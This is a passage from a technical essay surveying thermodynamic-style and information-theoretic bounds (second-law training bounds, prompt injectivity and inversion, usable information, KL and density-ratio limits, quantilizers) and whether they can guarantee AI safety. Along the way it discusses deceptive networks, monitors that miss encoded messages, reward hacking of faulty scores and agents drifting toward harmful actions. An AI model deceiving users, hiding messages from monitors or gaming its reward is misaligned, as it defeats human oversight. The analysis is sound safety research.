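The guarantee of a small gap applies at any one time chosen in advance, not at every checkpoint at once, so a search through a long run could still find a checkpoint with a large gap.

### The same bound for bad networks

For safety, one would like to bound the probability that training produces a network from some bad set, for example one that deceives its users. The second law has a version for this too. The largest value of the ratio p_t(θ)/p_∞(θ) also never increases, and at time zero it is Z exp(β sup L), where sup L is the largest loss that any initial network can have. Multiplying by p_∞/p_0, which is at most 1/Z, gives

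P_t(bad) ≤ exp(β sup L) × P_0(bad).

So no set of networks becomes more than exp(β sup L) times likelier than it was at initialisation.

With the same numbers, the factor is exp(6,900), or about 10^2997, even if no initial network has a loss above 0.69. The bound is therefore useless unless the initial probability of the bad networks was below 10^−2997. If the loss has no upper limit, the factor is infinite.

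More noise would tighten the bound, but training could then achieve very little. Suppose one initial network in a billion is bad and we want at most one trained network in a million to be bad. The factor must then be at most 1,000, so β can be at most 10. At that temperature, training can move the distribution by only 6.9 nats (10 bits), about as much as picking the best of a thousand random networks. Useful networks are also extremely rare at initialisation, and the bound restricts them just as much as equally rare harmful ones.

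The bound on test error also has to exclude a bad set, the networks whose training error is misleading by 0.059 or more. It works because the data make these networks very improbable at initialisation. With a million examples, a network picked at random has a chance of at most exp(−2 × 10⁶ × 0.059²), or roughly exp(−6,900), of being in this set, which is just small enough to offset the factor of exp(6,900). Nothing comparable makes deceptive networks rare at initialisation, and collecting more examples doesn't change how rare they are.

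The average-error guarantee can still apply to harm. The theorem allows any score between 0 and 1 in place of the error, even one unrelated to the loss, so the score can record whether an output is harmful. If the trained networks produce no harmful output in any of the million training situations, a sharper version of the theorem limits their average rate of harm in new situations to about 0.7%. This is a meaningful guarantee about behaviour, but a system that handled a million situations a day could still produce about 7,000 harmful outputs daily. The guarantee also requires the new situations to come from the same distribution as the training data, so it does not cover inputs chosen by an attacker.

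### Training with less noise

Real training usually has too little noise for these bounds to be informative. Maurer, Mirzaei and Pontil (2026), in *Generalization of Gibbs and Langevin Monte Carlo Algorithms in the Interpolation Regime*, point out that the bound of Harel and colleagues is the same for true and random labels, so it can't be informative once β exceeds the number of examples and a large network can fit either set of labels.

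Their remedy uses the data more fully. For training that has reached its stationary distribution, they write the divergence from initialisation as an area:

D(p_∞‖p_0) = ∫₀^β (average loss at inverse temperature γ − average loss at β) dγ.

Suppose the average loss stays at 0.69 up to γ = 1,000 and then drops to 0.05. The area is (0.69 − 0.05) × 1,000 = 640 nats, instead of the 6,900 we used above, and the bound on the gap falls from 0.059 to about 0.018. With random labels, the loss would stay high much longer and the area would be larger. So we can tell from the very noisy runs whether the less noisy ones will generalise. Before training reaches the stationary distribution, the bound lies between the two values and moves towards the smaller one.

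In the experiments, networks with two hidden layers learned to sort 8,000 MNIST or CIFAR-10 images into two classes, at values of β up to 64,000. With random labels, the training error fell to about 10%, while the bound on test error correctly stayed above 50%. With true labels, the bound was close to the measured test error. It was looser on the full ten-class MNIST, at 24.7% for a network with a test error of 3.4%.

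These figures are not proven guarantees, because the experiments used finite steps and, by the paper's estimate, the theory would need steps of around 10⁻⁷ to apply. Maurer and colleagues instead multiply the area by a correction factor, chosen so that the bound for random labels is 50%. The factor was 0.77 for MNIST and 0.89 for CIFAR-10. This correction worked in every case they tried, but the evidence for it is experimental.

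### Using the second law to prove that training works

A bound on bad networks is useful when the bad set is rare enough at the start, and in very wide networks some sets are. Tsipory, Gaash and colleagues (2026), in *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics*, use this to prove that noisy training reaches a low loss. They first replace the largest initial loss with an average. For any set of bad networks and any α > 1,

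P_t(bad) ≤ (E_0[exp(2(α − 1)βL)])^(1/2α) × P_0(bad)^((α − 1)/α).

This can be finite even when the loss has no upper limit, but it doesn't make the safety bound useful. If every initial network has a loss of 0.69, the right-hand side is a power of exp(6,900) × P_0(bad), so the bound is still informative only if P_0(bad) is below exp(−6,900).

The bad networks in the proof respond so similarly to different training examples that gradient descent can't fit all the examples. A wide network with random weights is very unlikely to be bad, and the inequality keeps that probability low throughout training. The average loss then falls exponentially to a floor that depends on the noise. The theorem covers squared error, smooth activations and a fixed number of layers. In experiments, the sensitivity of the networks' outputs to their weights changed noticeably from its initial value, so the proof isn't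 limited to lazy learning.

Up to constants and logarithms, the conditions require β to be at least the number of examples n, and the width to be at least βn. For a million examples, that means a trillion units per layer. But the bound on test error needs β to be well below n, so depending on the constants, there may be little or no range of temperatures in which both results are useful.

### The ideal-gas law

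A gas in equilibrium satisfies pV = RT, where p is the pressure, V the volume, T the temperature and R a constant. Sadrtdinov, Lobacheva and colleagues (2025), in *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics*, find the same equation for networks whose output does not depend on the length r of the weight vector. Batch normalisation can make a network behave this way. As with a single batch-normalised unit, the steps of SGD lengthen the weight vector and weight decay shortens it. The two balance at

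r⁴ = ησ²(d − 1)/(2λ),

where σ² is the strength of the noise, d is the number of weights and λ is the weight decay coefficient. With the following definitions this is exactly the gas law.

| Gas | Training |
|---|---|
| Pressure p | λ |
| Volume V | r²/2 |
| Temperature T | √[ηλσ²/(2(d − 1))] |
| Gas constant R | (d − 1)/2 |

Raising the weight decay 16-fold should halve the length of the weight vector, for example, just as compressing a gas makes it smaller.

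Sadrtdinov and colleagues trained a narrow version of ResNet-18, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10 for a million steps at many combinations of learning rate and weight decay. The length of the weight vector closely followed the formula, except when both settings were large. A less obvious prediction concerns the entropy S of the distribution over weights:

∂S/∂(ln η) − ∂S/∂(ln λ) = (d − 1)/2.

After smoothing the noisy entropy estimates, they found that the two sides agreed to within about 3%.

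Part of the analogy fails for real networks. The simple theory assumes equal noise in all directions, in which case the loss corresponds to energy. Real SGD noise differs between directions, so energy corresponds to some other function, and nobody has a formula for it. The theory also treats σ² as fixed, although its measured value changes with the learning rate and weight decay.

The gas law is an impressive description of training, and it may help people choose learning rates. But the "volume" is assumed to have no effect on the network's output. Two networks with the same weight directions and different volumes therefore behave identically, so the gas law fails the second of the four tests.

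### What ordinary SGD breaks

The second law needs few assumptions. SGD with a fixed learning rate and randomly drawn batches is a time-invariant Markov process, and if it has a stationary distribution, the divergence of the weights' distribution from it never increases. But to use this to bound the test error, we also need to know the stationary distribution.

| Assumption | Ordinary training |
|---|---|
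| Noise is equally strong in every direction | Noise from batches depends on the weights and is stronger in some directions, and may be absent in others |
| Steps are infinitely small | Steps are finite, which changes the stationary distribution |
| The rule stays the same | The learning rate usually changes during training |
| Weight decay matches the initial distribution | Developers set the two separately, or use no weight decay |

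The uneven noise is probably the hardest problem to fix. Huang and Deng stress that training with such noise may have no equilibrium of the form exp(−βL). If some directions have no noise, the weights may collapse onto a thin surface, and the divergence from the initial distribution can become infinite. Without weight decay or a limit on the weights, there may be no stationary distribution, and a large network could eventually memorise random labels.

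Developers could meet the assumptions by adding equal noise themselves. Harel and colleagues also suggest an extra test that accepts or rejects each step, which makes the stationary distribution exact despite finite steps. This would slow training, and at the temperatures the bounds require, it might prevent large models from learning much.

The guarantee can still hold after a second round of training if that round is also noisy and uses the same ratio of weight decay to noise. The bounds on the divergence then add. If the first round allowed 6,900 nats and the second starts with an average loss of 2 on a new task, the total at β = 10,000 is 26,900 nats. With only 10,000 examples of the new task, the bound on the gap exceeds 1 and is useless. This is a serious limitation because fine-tuning on small datasets is common.

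### Fadli's "Second Law of Intelligence"

Fadli's proposed law points in the opposite direction. Fadli claims that without constant corrective work, an AI system's "ethical entropy" rises of its own accord. If a system with weights θ pursues goal g_i with probability p(g_i; θ), its ethical entropy is

S = −Σ p(g_i; θ) ln p(g_i; θ).

Fadli suggests inferring these probabilities from behaviour. The score is highest when all goals have equal probability and zero when one goal has probability 1.

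The formula does not depend on which goal the developers intended, so a system that is certain of a wrong goal scores zero, the same as a perfectly aligned one. Fadli partly concedes this by calling zero perfect alignment "if that goal is the intended one". A system with a 90% chance of pursuing the intended goal and a 10% chance of pursuing a harmful one has S ≈ 0.33, and so does a system with those probabilities swapped.

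The proof also has a gap. Fadli splits the change in S into an entropy production rate σ, which is never negative, and alignment work γ, which counteracts it. If σ is never negative, S cannot fall when γ is zero, but that is what the theorem was supposed to establish. Fadli leaves the full derivation to supplementary materials and says in the main text that noise always raises S on average. This can't be true in general, because S has a maximum, and noise cannot raise it further.

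A small example contradicts the law. Suppose a system has two goals, one intended and one harmful, and the harmful one has probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). Training starts at θ = 0, where each goal has probability one half, and uses a faulty loss that rewards the harmful goal, −ln p(harmful). One gradient descent step with learning rate 1 raises θ to 0.5 and p(harmful) to 62%. The entropy S falls from 0.693 to 0.663, even though there was no corrective work and the system got worse. Adding a little noise doesn't change this.

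The experiment doesn't test the law either. Fadli describes a simulated language model with 7 billion parameters, in which S rose from 0.32 to 1.69 ± 1.08 without alignment work and went to zero with it. But the simulation was a numerical solution of Fadli's own equation and involved no neural network, so it shows only what the equation implies. The reported statistics are also inconsistent. With 20 trials per group, a mean of 1.69 and a standard deviation of 1.08 give a t-value of about 7, not the reported 14.2.

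Fadli's intuition is that random movement of the weights should lead to misalignment, because far more settings are misaligned than aligned. But far more settings also fail to classify images than succeed, and noisy training still finds ones that succeed, because the loss counteracts the noise. Under the actual second law, the distribution over weights approaches a stationary distribution determined by both the loss and the noise. Depending on the loss, that distribution may be better or worse aligned than the starting point. The score −ln p(intended goal) would measure misalignment, since it is zero only for a system certain of the right goal and infinite for one certain of a wrong goal. But training can raise or lower this score, so it isn't a monotone quantity.

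## Quantities kept or lost as an input passes through a trained network

Once training ends, the weights stay fixed, and the input changes as it passes from layer to layer. A law about this process would describe the network people use and would not depend on the choice of optimiser.

### What successive layers can lose

The mutual information I(X; T) measures how much one learns about an input X from a layer's activations T, the numbers that the layer computes. It is the KL divergence between the joint distribution of X and T and the distribution they would have if they were independent. By the data-processing inequality, information about anything outside the network, such as the correct label Y, can only stay the same or fall with depth:

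I(Y; T₁) ≥ I(Y; T₂) ≥ I(Y; T₃) ≥ …

In the 2010s, researchers built a theory of deep learning, the information bottleneck, around these quantities. In this theory, a good layer keeps the information needed to predict the label and discards the rest of the input, so I(X; T) should fall during training while I(Y; T) stays high. Plots of the two quantities appeared to show I(X; T) falling.

The mutual information I(X; T) between the input X and a layer's output T is hard to use because most trained networks contain no randomness. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) points out that in such networks I(X; T) is infinite for tanh or sigmoid units if the inputs vary continuously. For a finite set of inputs, it equals the entropy of that set, whatever the weights. With 1,000 equally likely images, every layer has ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9 nats of information about the input, before and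 after training. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) describes such values as vacuous.

The plots showed a fall because researchers had sorted each unit's output into bins before computing the information. For example, suppose a single unit tanh(wx) receives four equally likely inputs, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and its outputs are sorted into bins of width 0.1. At w = 0.1 the outputs are about 0.0997, 0.197, 0.291 and 0.380. Each falls into a different bin, so the binned information is ln 4 ≈ 1.39 nats. At w = 1 the outputs are about 0.76, 0.96, 0.995 and 0.999. The last three share a bin, so the binned information drops to 0.56 nats. The true information is 1.39 nats in both cases, because the four outputs still differ.

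Binned information measures how tightly the activations crowd together, but it depends on the width of the bins. The data-processing inequality holds for the unbinned information, which is constant, but not for the binned information. The next layer works with the exact activations, so it can spread crowded values apart again and raise the binned information.

ReLU units can lose information because they turn every negative number into zero, but information bottleneck theory has other problems in ReLU networks. Some later work, such as *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?* (2023), assumes a finite set of possible inputs to keep the mutual information finite. *A Critical Review of Information Bottleneck Theory and its Applications* (2021) notes that binning becomes impractical when a layer has many units.

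### Language models keep the whole prompt

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that a transformer language model almost surely loses no information about its prompt. The theorem concerns the activations at the last position of the prompt, from which the model predicts the next token. If the initial weights come from a continuous random distribution, and training takes any finite number of gradient descent or SGD steps of size below 1, then with probability one the map from prompts to these activations is injective, meaning that no two prompts give the same activations. This holds even though many parts of a transformer seem to destroy information. Normalisation, for example, divides a vector by its length, which sends (1, 2) and (2, 4) to the same point.

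The proof has four steps:

1. For two given prompts, let h(θ) be the squared distance between their last activations. With smooth components such as GELU and softmax, h is a real-analytic function of the weights, which means that it equals a power series around every point.
2. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. For instance, (θ² − θ)² is zero only at 0 and 1.
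3. It isn't zero everywhere, because one can choose weights that separate the two prompts. One way is to make an attention head copy the first token at which they differ.
4. Random initial weights therefore have no chance of landing exactly where h is zero. A gradient step can stretch or bend the distribution of the weights, but cannot squash it onto a set without volume.

Unlike most of the conserved quantities in earlier sections, this property holds under finite steps and random batches. Someone can still break it on purpose, for example by giving two tokens the same embedding (the vector that represents a token at the input). Rounding also breaks it for long prompts. If 4,096 activations are stored at 16 bits each, they have at most 2^65,536 possible states, which is fewer than the number of possible 4,000-token prompts with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens.

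Nikolaou and colleagues looked for collisions in practice by comparing the last activations of 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages, code and other text, about 5 billion pairs in all. They counted any distance below 0.000001 as a collision and found none. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.62 apart after the last. They then took the ten prompts with the closest activations and extended each with every token in the vocabulary. This gave more than 343 billion pairs for Gemma3-1B, and none collided. They also found no collisions in models whose weights had been rounded to 8 or 4 bits.

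The same work includes an algorithm, SIPIT, that recovers the prompt from the activations at every position in one layer. The activations at the first position depend only on the first token, so SIPIT tries candidate tokens until one reproduces them, then repeats this for each later position in turn. For a 20-token prompt and GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000, this takes at most about a million trials, out of about 10^94 possible prompts. On 100 such prompts, SIPIT recovered every token, in 28 seconds on average. Recovery from the last position alone is possible in principle, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for future work.

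This result matters for privacy because companies that store or transmit activations, for instance to avoid recomputing them in a long conversation, are in effect handling the user's text. A developer can't assume that a password in the prompt has disappeared by the fortieth layer. The result concerns prompts, not training data, so it doesn't show whether the weights contain personal records.

*Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) states that language models are invertible only for a restricted set of possible inputs. A search over arbitrary inputs may find one that approximately reproduces a model's output but does not resemble the original input.

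Injectivity guarantees almost nothing about behaviour, because a model can keep a fact without using it. Let p be 1 if a user has permission for some action and 0 otherwise, and suppose that a model acts with probability 1/(1 + e^(−z)). One model computes z = 8p − 5 and another computes z = 3 + 0.001p. Both retain p perfectly, but the first acts 95% of the time with permission and 0.7% of the time without, while the second acts 95% of the time either way.

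### Information that an observer can use

Mutual information ignores the cost of extracting what is there. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replace it with a quantity that depends on a set V of prediction rules available to an observer. Let H_V(Y|X) be the lowest average loss, −ln of the probability given to the correct Y, that any rule in V achieves when it sees X. Let H_V(Y) be the lowest loss without X. The usable information is

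I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X).

If V contains every possible rule, this is ordinary mutual information.

A one-bit cipher shows how processing can increase it. Let m be a secret message, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and k a random key bit. The ciphertext c is 0 if m and k are equal and 1 if they differ. An observer who has both c and k has all the information about m, ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats. But suppose this observer can only use logistic regression, which bases its prediction on a weighted sum of c and k. Each value of c goes with m = 0 and m = 1 equally often, and so does each value of k, and no weighted sum does better than guessing. The usable information is zero. Now let a layer with two ReLU units compute

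ReLU(c + k) − 2 ReLU(c + k − 1),

which equals m in all four cases. The same observer can now read off the message, and the usable information rises from zero to 0.69 nats.

Xu and colleagues make the same point with RSA, a real encryption scheme. The ciphertext and the public key determine the message, so an observer with unlimited computing power loses no information through encryption. For any realistic reader, decryption creates usable information. Xu and colleagues present this as a violation of the data-processing inequality, while *Data Checklist* (2024) describes processing as making existing information more usable, which violates nothing. Both accounts agree that processing cannot increase Shannon information but often increases the information a limited observer can use.

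A monitor that reads a model's outputs may find nothing harmful in an encoded message that the recipient can easily decode. So a proof that an output has little usable information about a secret is useful only if the attacker can't compute more than the observer the proof assumes.

### Epiplexity

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, go further and separate what a limited observer can learn from what looks random to that observer. Consider all programs that assign probabilities to the data X within a time limit T. Choose the program P that minimises

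length of P + average of log₂ 1/P(X),

where the second term is the number of bits needed to encode the data with the program's help. The length of the best program is the epiplexity of the data, and the second term is their time-bounded entropy. Random noise has high entropy and almost no epiplexity, because a very short program describes it as well as any other.

A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a long sequence. If it turns a 256-bit seed into a million bits, the output has at most 256 bits of Shannon entropy. Finzi and colleagues prove that for a secure generator and any observer limited to polynomial time, the output's time-bounded entropy is close to its full length, while its epiplexity stays close to a constant. So a deterministic program can greatly increase the information apparent to such an observer, even though it cannot increase Shannon entropy.

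Computation can also create structure. In one experiment, language models were trained to predict the result of 48 steps of a cellular automaton, a row of 64 black or white cells that all follow the same simple rule. Rule 15 gave data with little entropy or epiplexity, and rule 30 gave data that looked random. Under rule 54, the models kept learning with longer training, and the epiplexity was high. Reordering records of chess games to put the final position before the moves, instead of after them, made the data harder to predict but also raised their epiplexity.

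These results undermine the safety argument that a model cannot learn a skill missing from its training data. In another experiment, the data came from random processes with eight symbols, and the model saw only some of the probabilities that governed each process. The model had to learn to infer the missing probabilities from the sequence so far, which the program that generated the data didn't need to do because it had all of them.

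The sum of epiplexity and time-bounded entropy is monotone. It can't rise when the time limit increases, because every program that met the old limit also meets the new one. But this compares observers with different time limits, and doesn't constrain what happens inside a network. Epiplexity alone usually grows with computing power, though Finzi and colleagues found an exception. They also stress that it measures how much structure a model extracts, not whether that structure helps with a particular task. For example, a dataset about repairing engines and one about sabotaging them could have the same epiplexity.

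### An energy that rises through attention layers

A more physical candidate comes from treating tokens as particles. In *A Mathematical Perspective on Transformers* (2023), Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues represent each of n tokens as a point xᵢ on a sphere and treat depth as continuous time. In the simplest version, each token moves towards a weighted average of all the tokens, with weights proportional to exp(β xᵢ·xⱼ). Here β sets how strongly attention favours nearby tokens. Normalisation keeps the tokens on the sphere. The interaction energy is

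E = (1/2βn²) Σᵢ Σⱼ exp(β xᵢ·xⱼ),

which is largest when all the tokens coincide.

The slope of E with respect to token i is Zᵢ/n times the token's velocity, where Zᵢ is the average of exp(β xᵢ·xⱼ) over all j. So as the tokens move,

dE/dt = (1/n) Σᵢ Zᵢ |dxᵢ/dt|²,

which is never negative. With two tokens at right angles and β = 1, E is 0.93. It reaches 1.09 when the angle has shrunk to 60 degrees, and approaches 1.36 as the tokens merge. With many tokens, several clusters usually form quickly and then merge very slowly. Rigollet (2025), in *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers*, describes these long-lived clusters and shows that the choice of normalisation changes how fast tokens contract. Tokens that get closer and closer need not ever coincide exactly, so clustering doesn't contradict injectivity.

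The law holds only if the matrix that determines the attention scores is symmetric and the value matrix equals it. If the scores use the identity matrix and the value matrix is minus the identity, tokens repel one another and the energy falls. A network that alternated such layers with matched ones could therefore raise and lower the energy repeatedly. *Quantitative Clustering in Mean-Field Transformer Models* (2025) also treats the matched case separately from general learned matrices. Peyré (2025) notes in *Optimal and Diffusion Transports in Machine Learning* that even matched weights do not make attention a gradient flow in the standard geometry for distributions, though Geshkovski and colleagues restore that structure by changing the geometry.

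The basic model also has one attention head and no feedforward layers. *Gradient Flow Structure and Quantitative Dynamics of Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2026) proves that the total energy of several heads is monotone under its assumptions, but identifies an obstacle to proving this for each head individually.

Trained models show some clustering. Geshkovski and colleagues passed one Wikipedia paragraph through ALBERT XLarge v2, a model that reuses the same weights in every layer. The tokens became more alike through its 24 layers, and more so when the team doubled the number of layers to 48. *Dynamical Properties of Tokens in Self-Attention and Effects of Positional Encoding* (2025) reports clusters in a 24-layer model trained with constrained matrices, and similar behaviour in an unconstrained GPT-2. These results are evidence of a tendency to cluster, but they don't show that the energy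 rises at every layer.

Training can also reverse the tendency of tokens to cluster. Isobe, Inoue and Imaizumi (2026), in *Training-Induced Escape from Token Clustering in a Mean-Field Formulation of Transformers*, add a trainable feedforward part and some noise to the particle model. They prove that a single step of gradient descent can push tokens out of a cluster near the last layers. With full training, the tokens cluster early, stay together through the middle layers and may separate just before the output. This pattern also appeared without noise in their simulations with 64 tokens, but they did not test pretrained transformers.

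Even an energy law that held exactly would not separate harmful from useful behaviour. In Isobe and colleagues' model, the two lowest-energy states (they define energy with the opposite sign) are clusters at opposite points of the sphere, with equal energy. If the output layer turned one cluster into a refusal and the other into compliance, both clusters would still have the same energy.

### Predictions that should not drift

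Two further proposals concern what a model writes. The martingale property is a conservation law for averages. A prediction may change as evidence arrives, but its expected value after the next observation must equal its current value. Suppose someone considers every bias of a coin equally likely and then sees 7 heads in 10 tosses. Bayes' rule gives heads a probability of 8/12, or 0.667, on the next toss. Another head would raise that probability to 9/13, and a tail would lower it to 8/13. The average of these two values, weighted by the current probabilities of a head and a tail, is still 0.667.

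Some researchers have suggested that language models make Bayesian predictions of this kind when they learn from examples in a prompt. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024) tests this idea on data whose order should not matter, such as coin tosses and invented patients with a new disease. In the disease experiment, the model received 100 observations and then generated 80 continuations of 50 observations each. The test compares the drift in these continuations with that in 300 sets of continuations from a true Bayesian model. The paper reports violations of the martingale property, so the property is at best an approximate law for these models.

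If the property did hold, a model that initially gave a harmful event a low probability would rarely come to give it a high one. A probability that starts at 1% and has no average drift can reach 50% in at most 2% of continuations, because otherwise its average would exceed 1%. But this bound assumes that each new observation is drawn from the model's own predictions. In a conversation, the user supplies much of the text, and an attacker can choose whatever evidence moves the prediction furthest. The property also permits any starting value, so a model that gives a harmful answer with probability 90%, whatever it reads, satisfies it.

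### Detailed balance in agents

Song, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Detailed Balance in Large-Language-Model-Driven Agents*, propose that agents behave like physical systems in equilibrium. The agent repeatedly gives a language model its current state f, such as a word or a formula, and takes the model's answer g as its next state. Detailed balance means that in the long run the agent moves from f to g as often as from g to f. There is then a potential V, a number for each state, with

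ln [P(f → g)/P(g → f)] = V(f) − V(g).

If a move from f to g has probability 20% and the move back has probability 10%, V is ln 2 ≈ 0.69 lower at g than at f. The differences in V must add up to zero around any closed loop, so the product of the probabilities around the loop is the same in both directions.

In one task, the models were given a word and had to reply with another whose letters add up to 100 (A = 1, Z = 26). In 20,000 attempts each, Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced 5 valid words, Gemini 2.5 Flash produced 13 and GPT-5 Nano produced 645. The 140 three-word loops in GPT-5 Nano's data were consistent with detailed balance within sampling error. A second agent, which proposed formulas to fit a dataset, made 50,228 recorded transitions.

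For each task, Song and colleagues fitted a potential and measured the correlation between the two sides of the equation. Fitting alone creates some correlation, so they repeated the analysis on transitions with random destinations and on simulated transitions that obey detailed balance.

| Task | Random destinations | Measured | Simulated balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-letter words starting with S | 0.17 | 0.58 | 0.88 |
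| Numbers whose digits add up to 15 | 0.34 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Words with a letter sum divisible by 10 | 0.52 | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| Words with a letter sum of 100 | 0.15 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Formulas | 0.00 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Random strings, GPT-5 Nano | 0.16 | 0.37 | 0.86 |
| Random strings, Qwen2.5 | 0.15 | 0.43 | 0.95 |

The formula agent comes close to detailed balance, but the result for five-letter words is much weaker. Two of the other results are based on only 15 and 7 pairs of states, respectively. Detailed balance failed in the last two rows, where the states were meaningless strings. Song and colleagues expect it may also fail for agents that rely heavily on tools and their surroundings, which have the most opportunity to do harm.

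The potential is not monotone either. Song and colleagues used an explicit formula for the potential and found that 70% of the formula agent's common transitions lowered it and 26% raised it. Detailed balance requires some increases, because any transition that lowers the potential must also be possible in reverse.

Detailed balance would provide a forecast of how often an agent visits each state in the long run. A harmful state whose potential is 10 higher than a safe state's would occur e^(−10) times as often, or about once for every 22,000 visits to the safe state. But measuring that difference requires first observing the agent enter the harmful state. With 20,000 samples per state, differences much above ln 20,000 ≈ 9.9 cannot be measured, so the method is least informative about rare disasters. Detailed balance also does not require harmful states to have high potential, so an agent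 that drifts towards deleting its user's files can satisfy it exactly.

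## Limits on how far training can move a network from a reference

We can use detailed balance to forecast only harms that someone has already seen an agent cause. Another approach starts from a model that people trust to avoid a particular harm, and limits how far training can move a new model away from it. The trusted model's behaviour is the reference distribution. If the harm is rare enough under the reference and the limit is tight enough, the harm must also be rare in the new model, and we can know this without inspecting the weights. How rare it must be depends heavily on how we measure the distance between the two models.

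### What a KL budget allows

Let E be a harmful event with probability p under the reference and q under the new model. By the data-processing inequality, sorting answers into E and not-E cannot raise the KL divergence, so

KL ≥ q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln[(1 − q)/(1 − p)].

The sum q ln q + (1 − q) ln(1 − q) is never below −ln 2, and −(1 − q) ln(1 − p) is never negative. This leaves KL ≥ q ln(1/p) − ln 2, or

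q ≤ (KL + ln 2)/ln(1/p).

For p = 10⁻⁹, ln(1/p) is about 20.7, so a budget of 5 nats allows q to reach 5.69/20.7, or about 0.27. The simplification barely loosens the bound here, because a model that produces E 26.9% of the time, and otherwise answers exactly as the reference does, is 5 nats from the reference.

The bound is weak because KL grows only with the logarithm of how much likelier an event has become. Making E a hundred million times likelier adds 18 nats to that logarithm, and this enters the KL only in proportion to how often E occurs in the new model's answers. To guarantee that q stays below one in a million, the KL would have to be limited to about 0.000006 nats, which allows almost no training.

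### Ratio bounds and best-of-n selection

A density-ratio bound is stricter. It requires every answer y to be at most M times as likely as it is under the reference, so P(y) ≤ M·Q(y). Summing over the answers in E gives P(E) ≤ M·Q(E). The earlier bound on bad networks has this form, with randomly initialised networks as the reference, but its M is too large for the bound to be useful.

Best-of-n selection can keep M small without any training. The reference model writes n answers, a reward function scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. That answer can be in E only if at least one of the n answers is, which has probability at most np. So M is at most n, however wrong the reward function is.

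*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the KL divergence of best-of-n from the reference is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, a formula many papers treat as exact. If there are two equally likely answers, the divergence cannot exceed ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. For n = 400 the formula gives 4.99 nats, about the same as the budget above. But best-of-400 can raise the probability of a one-in-a-billion event to at most 4 × 10⁻⁷, whereas a KL budget of that size alone allows 0.27, nearly 700,000 times as much.

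A ratio bound of M implies that the KL divergence is at most ln M, but no limit on KL implies a ratio bound. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) proves that, under mild assumptions, best-of-n and the best policy within a KL limit get close to each other as outputs get longer. The paper measures this closeness in KL, so a model trained to imitate best-of-n may come very close to it and still lose the ratio bound's guarantee about rare events.

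### Quantilizers

In 2015 Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on AI alignment, proposed an agent built on the same ratio, called a quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the work, gives the example of an agent that is meant to win money on the stock market and has no regard for whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer ranks the possible actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction f of the reference distribution, and picks from that group at random, in proportion to the reference probabilities. Each action in the group becomes 1/f times as likely as before and the probability of the rest drops to zero, apart from a small correction for an action that straddles the cut-off, so M = 1/f.

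Suppose human traders choose among 1,000 plans with equal probability, and the most profitable plan would crash the market. A maximiser picks that plan every time. A quantilizer with f = 0.1 picks it 1% of the time, compared with 0.1% for the traders. The quantilizer's expected harm is at most ten times the traders', for any measure of harm that is never negative, including harms nobody has thought of.

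Taylor also proved that no other strategy with this cost guarantee achieves a higher expected utility. The worst possible cost function puts all the cost on the action whose probability has grown by the largest factor. Guaranteeing at most ten times the original expected cost therefore requires that no action become more than ten times as likely. Within that limit, expected utility is highest when the increases go to the actions with the highest utility.

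*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that the guarantee holds if the utility function can leave out harms but cannot leave out unlimited benefits. If it can leave out both, plain imitation of the reference still has a guarantee but a quantilizer does not, because quantilizing may discard the ordinary actions that provided a benefit the function left out.

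Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with faulty scores, such as one that gave a hopping robot points for leaning forward. In all three, reinforcement learning exploited the faulty score, and quantilizers did better than reinforcement learning on the true goal. A quantilizer with f = 0.01 also clearly beat imitation at hopping, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation at driving a car up a hill and at pinball, although pinball was the only task where the theory gave a guarantee. The quantilizers were networks trained on the top-scoring human demonstrations, so they satisfied the ratio bound only approximately.

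### How ratios multiply

When an agent makes many choices, the limit applies to each one separately, so the possible increases in probability multiply. If the agent takes 20 actions and selects each as the best of four samples, a whole sequence of actions can become up to 4²⁰, or about 10¹², times more likely. For a harmful sequence with probability 10⁻⁹ under the reference, the bound on its new probability exceeds 1 and therefore guarantees nothing.

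The main danger is harm that consists of many ordinary steps. Suppose each of 20 steps has a one-in-four chance under the reference. The full sequence then happens about once in a trillion runs. If the reward function favours these steps, best-of-four sampling at each step raises the chance of each one to 1 − (3/4)⁴, or 68%, and the full sequence happens about once in 2,000 runs.

Selecting among whole plans avoids this. The best of four complete 20-step plans has M = 4, though this also applies much less optimisation. The bound is also tighter for harms that a single action can cause. If each action has at most a one-in-a-billion chance of harm under the reference, whatever came before, the total chance of harm over 20 best-of-four choices is at most 80 in a billion. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* generalises this easier case, in which costs are independent between steps, and gives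 an efficient algorithm for finding the best policy. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

### What a KL penalty does in practice

Developers usually control drift with a penalty rather than a quantilizer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train a reward model on people's preferences, then train the language model to maximise

average reward − β × KL,

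where β is now the strength of the penalty. The ideal solution gives each answer a probability proportional to Q(y) exp(r(y)/β), where r is the reward. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, no answer becomes more than e^(1/β) times likelier. With β = 0.2 that factor is 148. So the exact optimum satisfies a ratio bound, provided the reward is bounded and training actually gets there.

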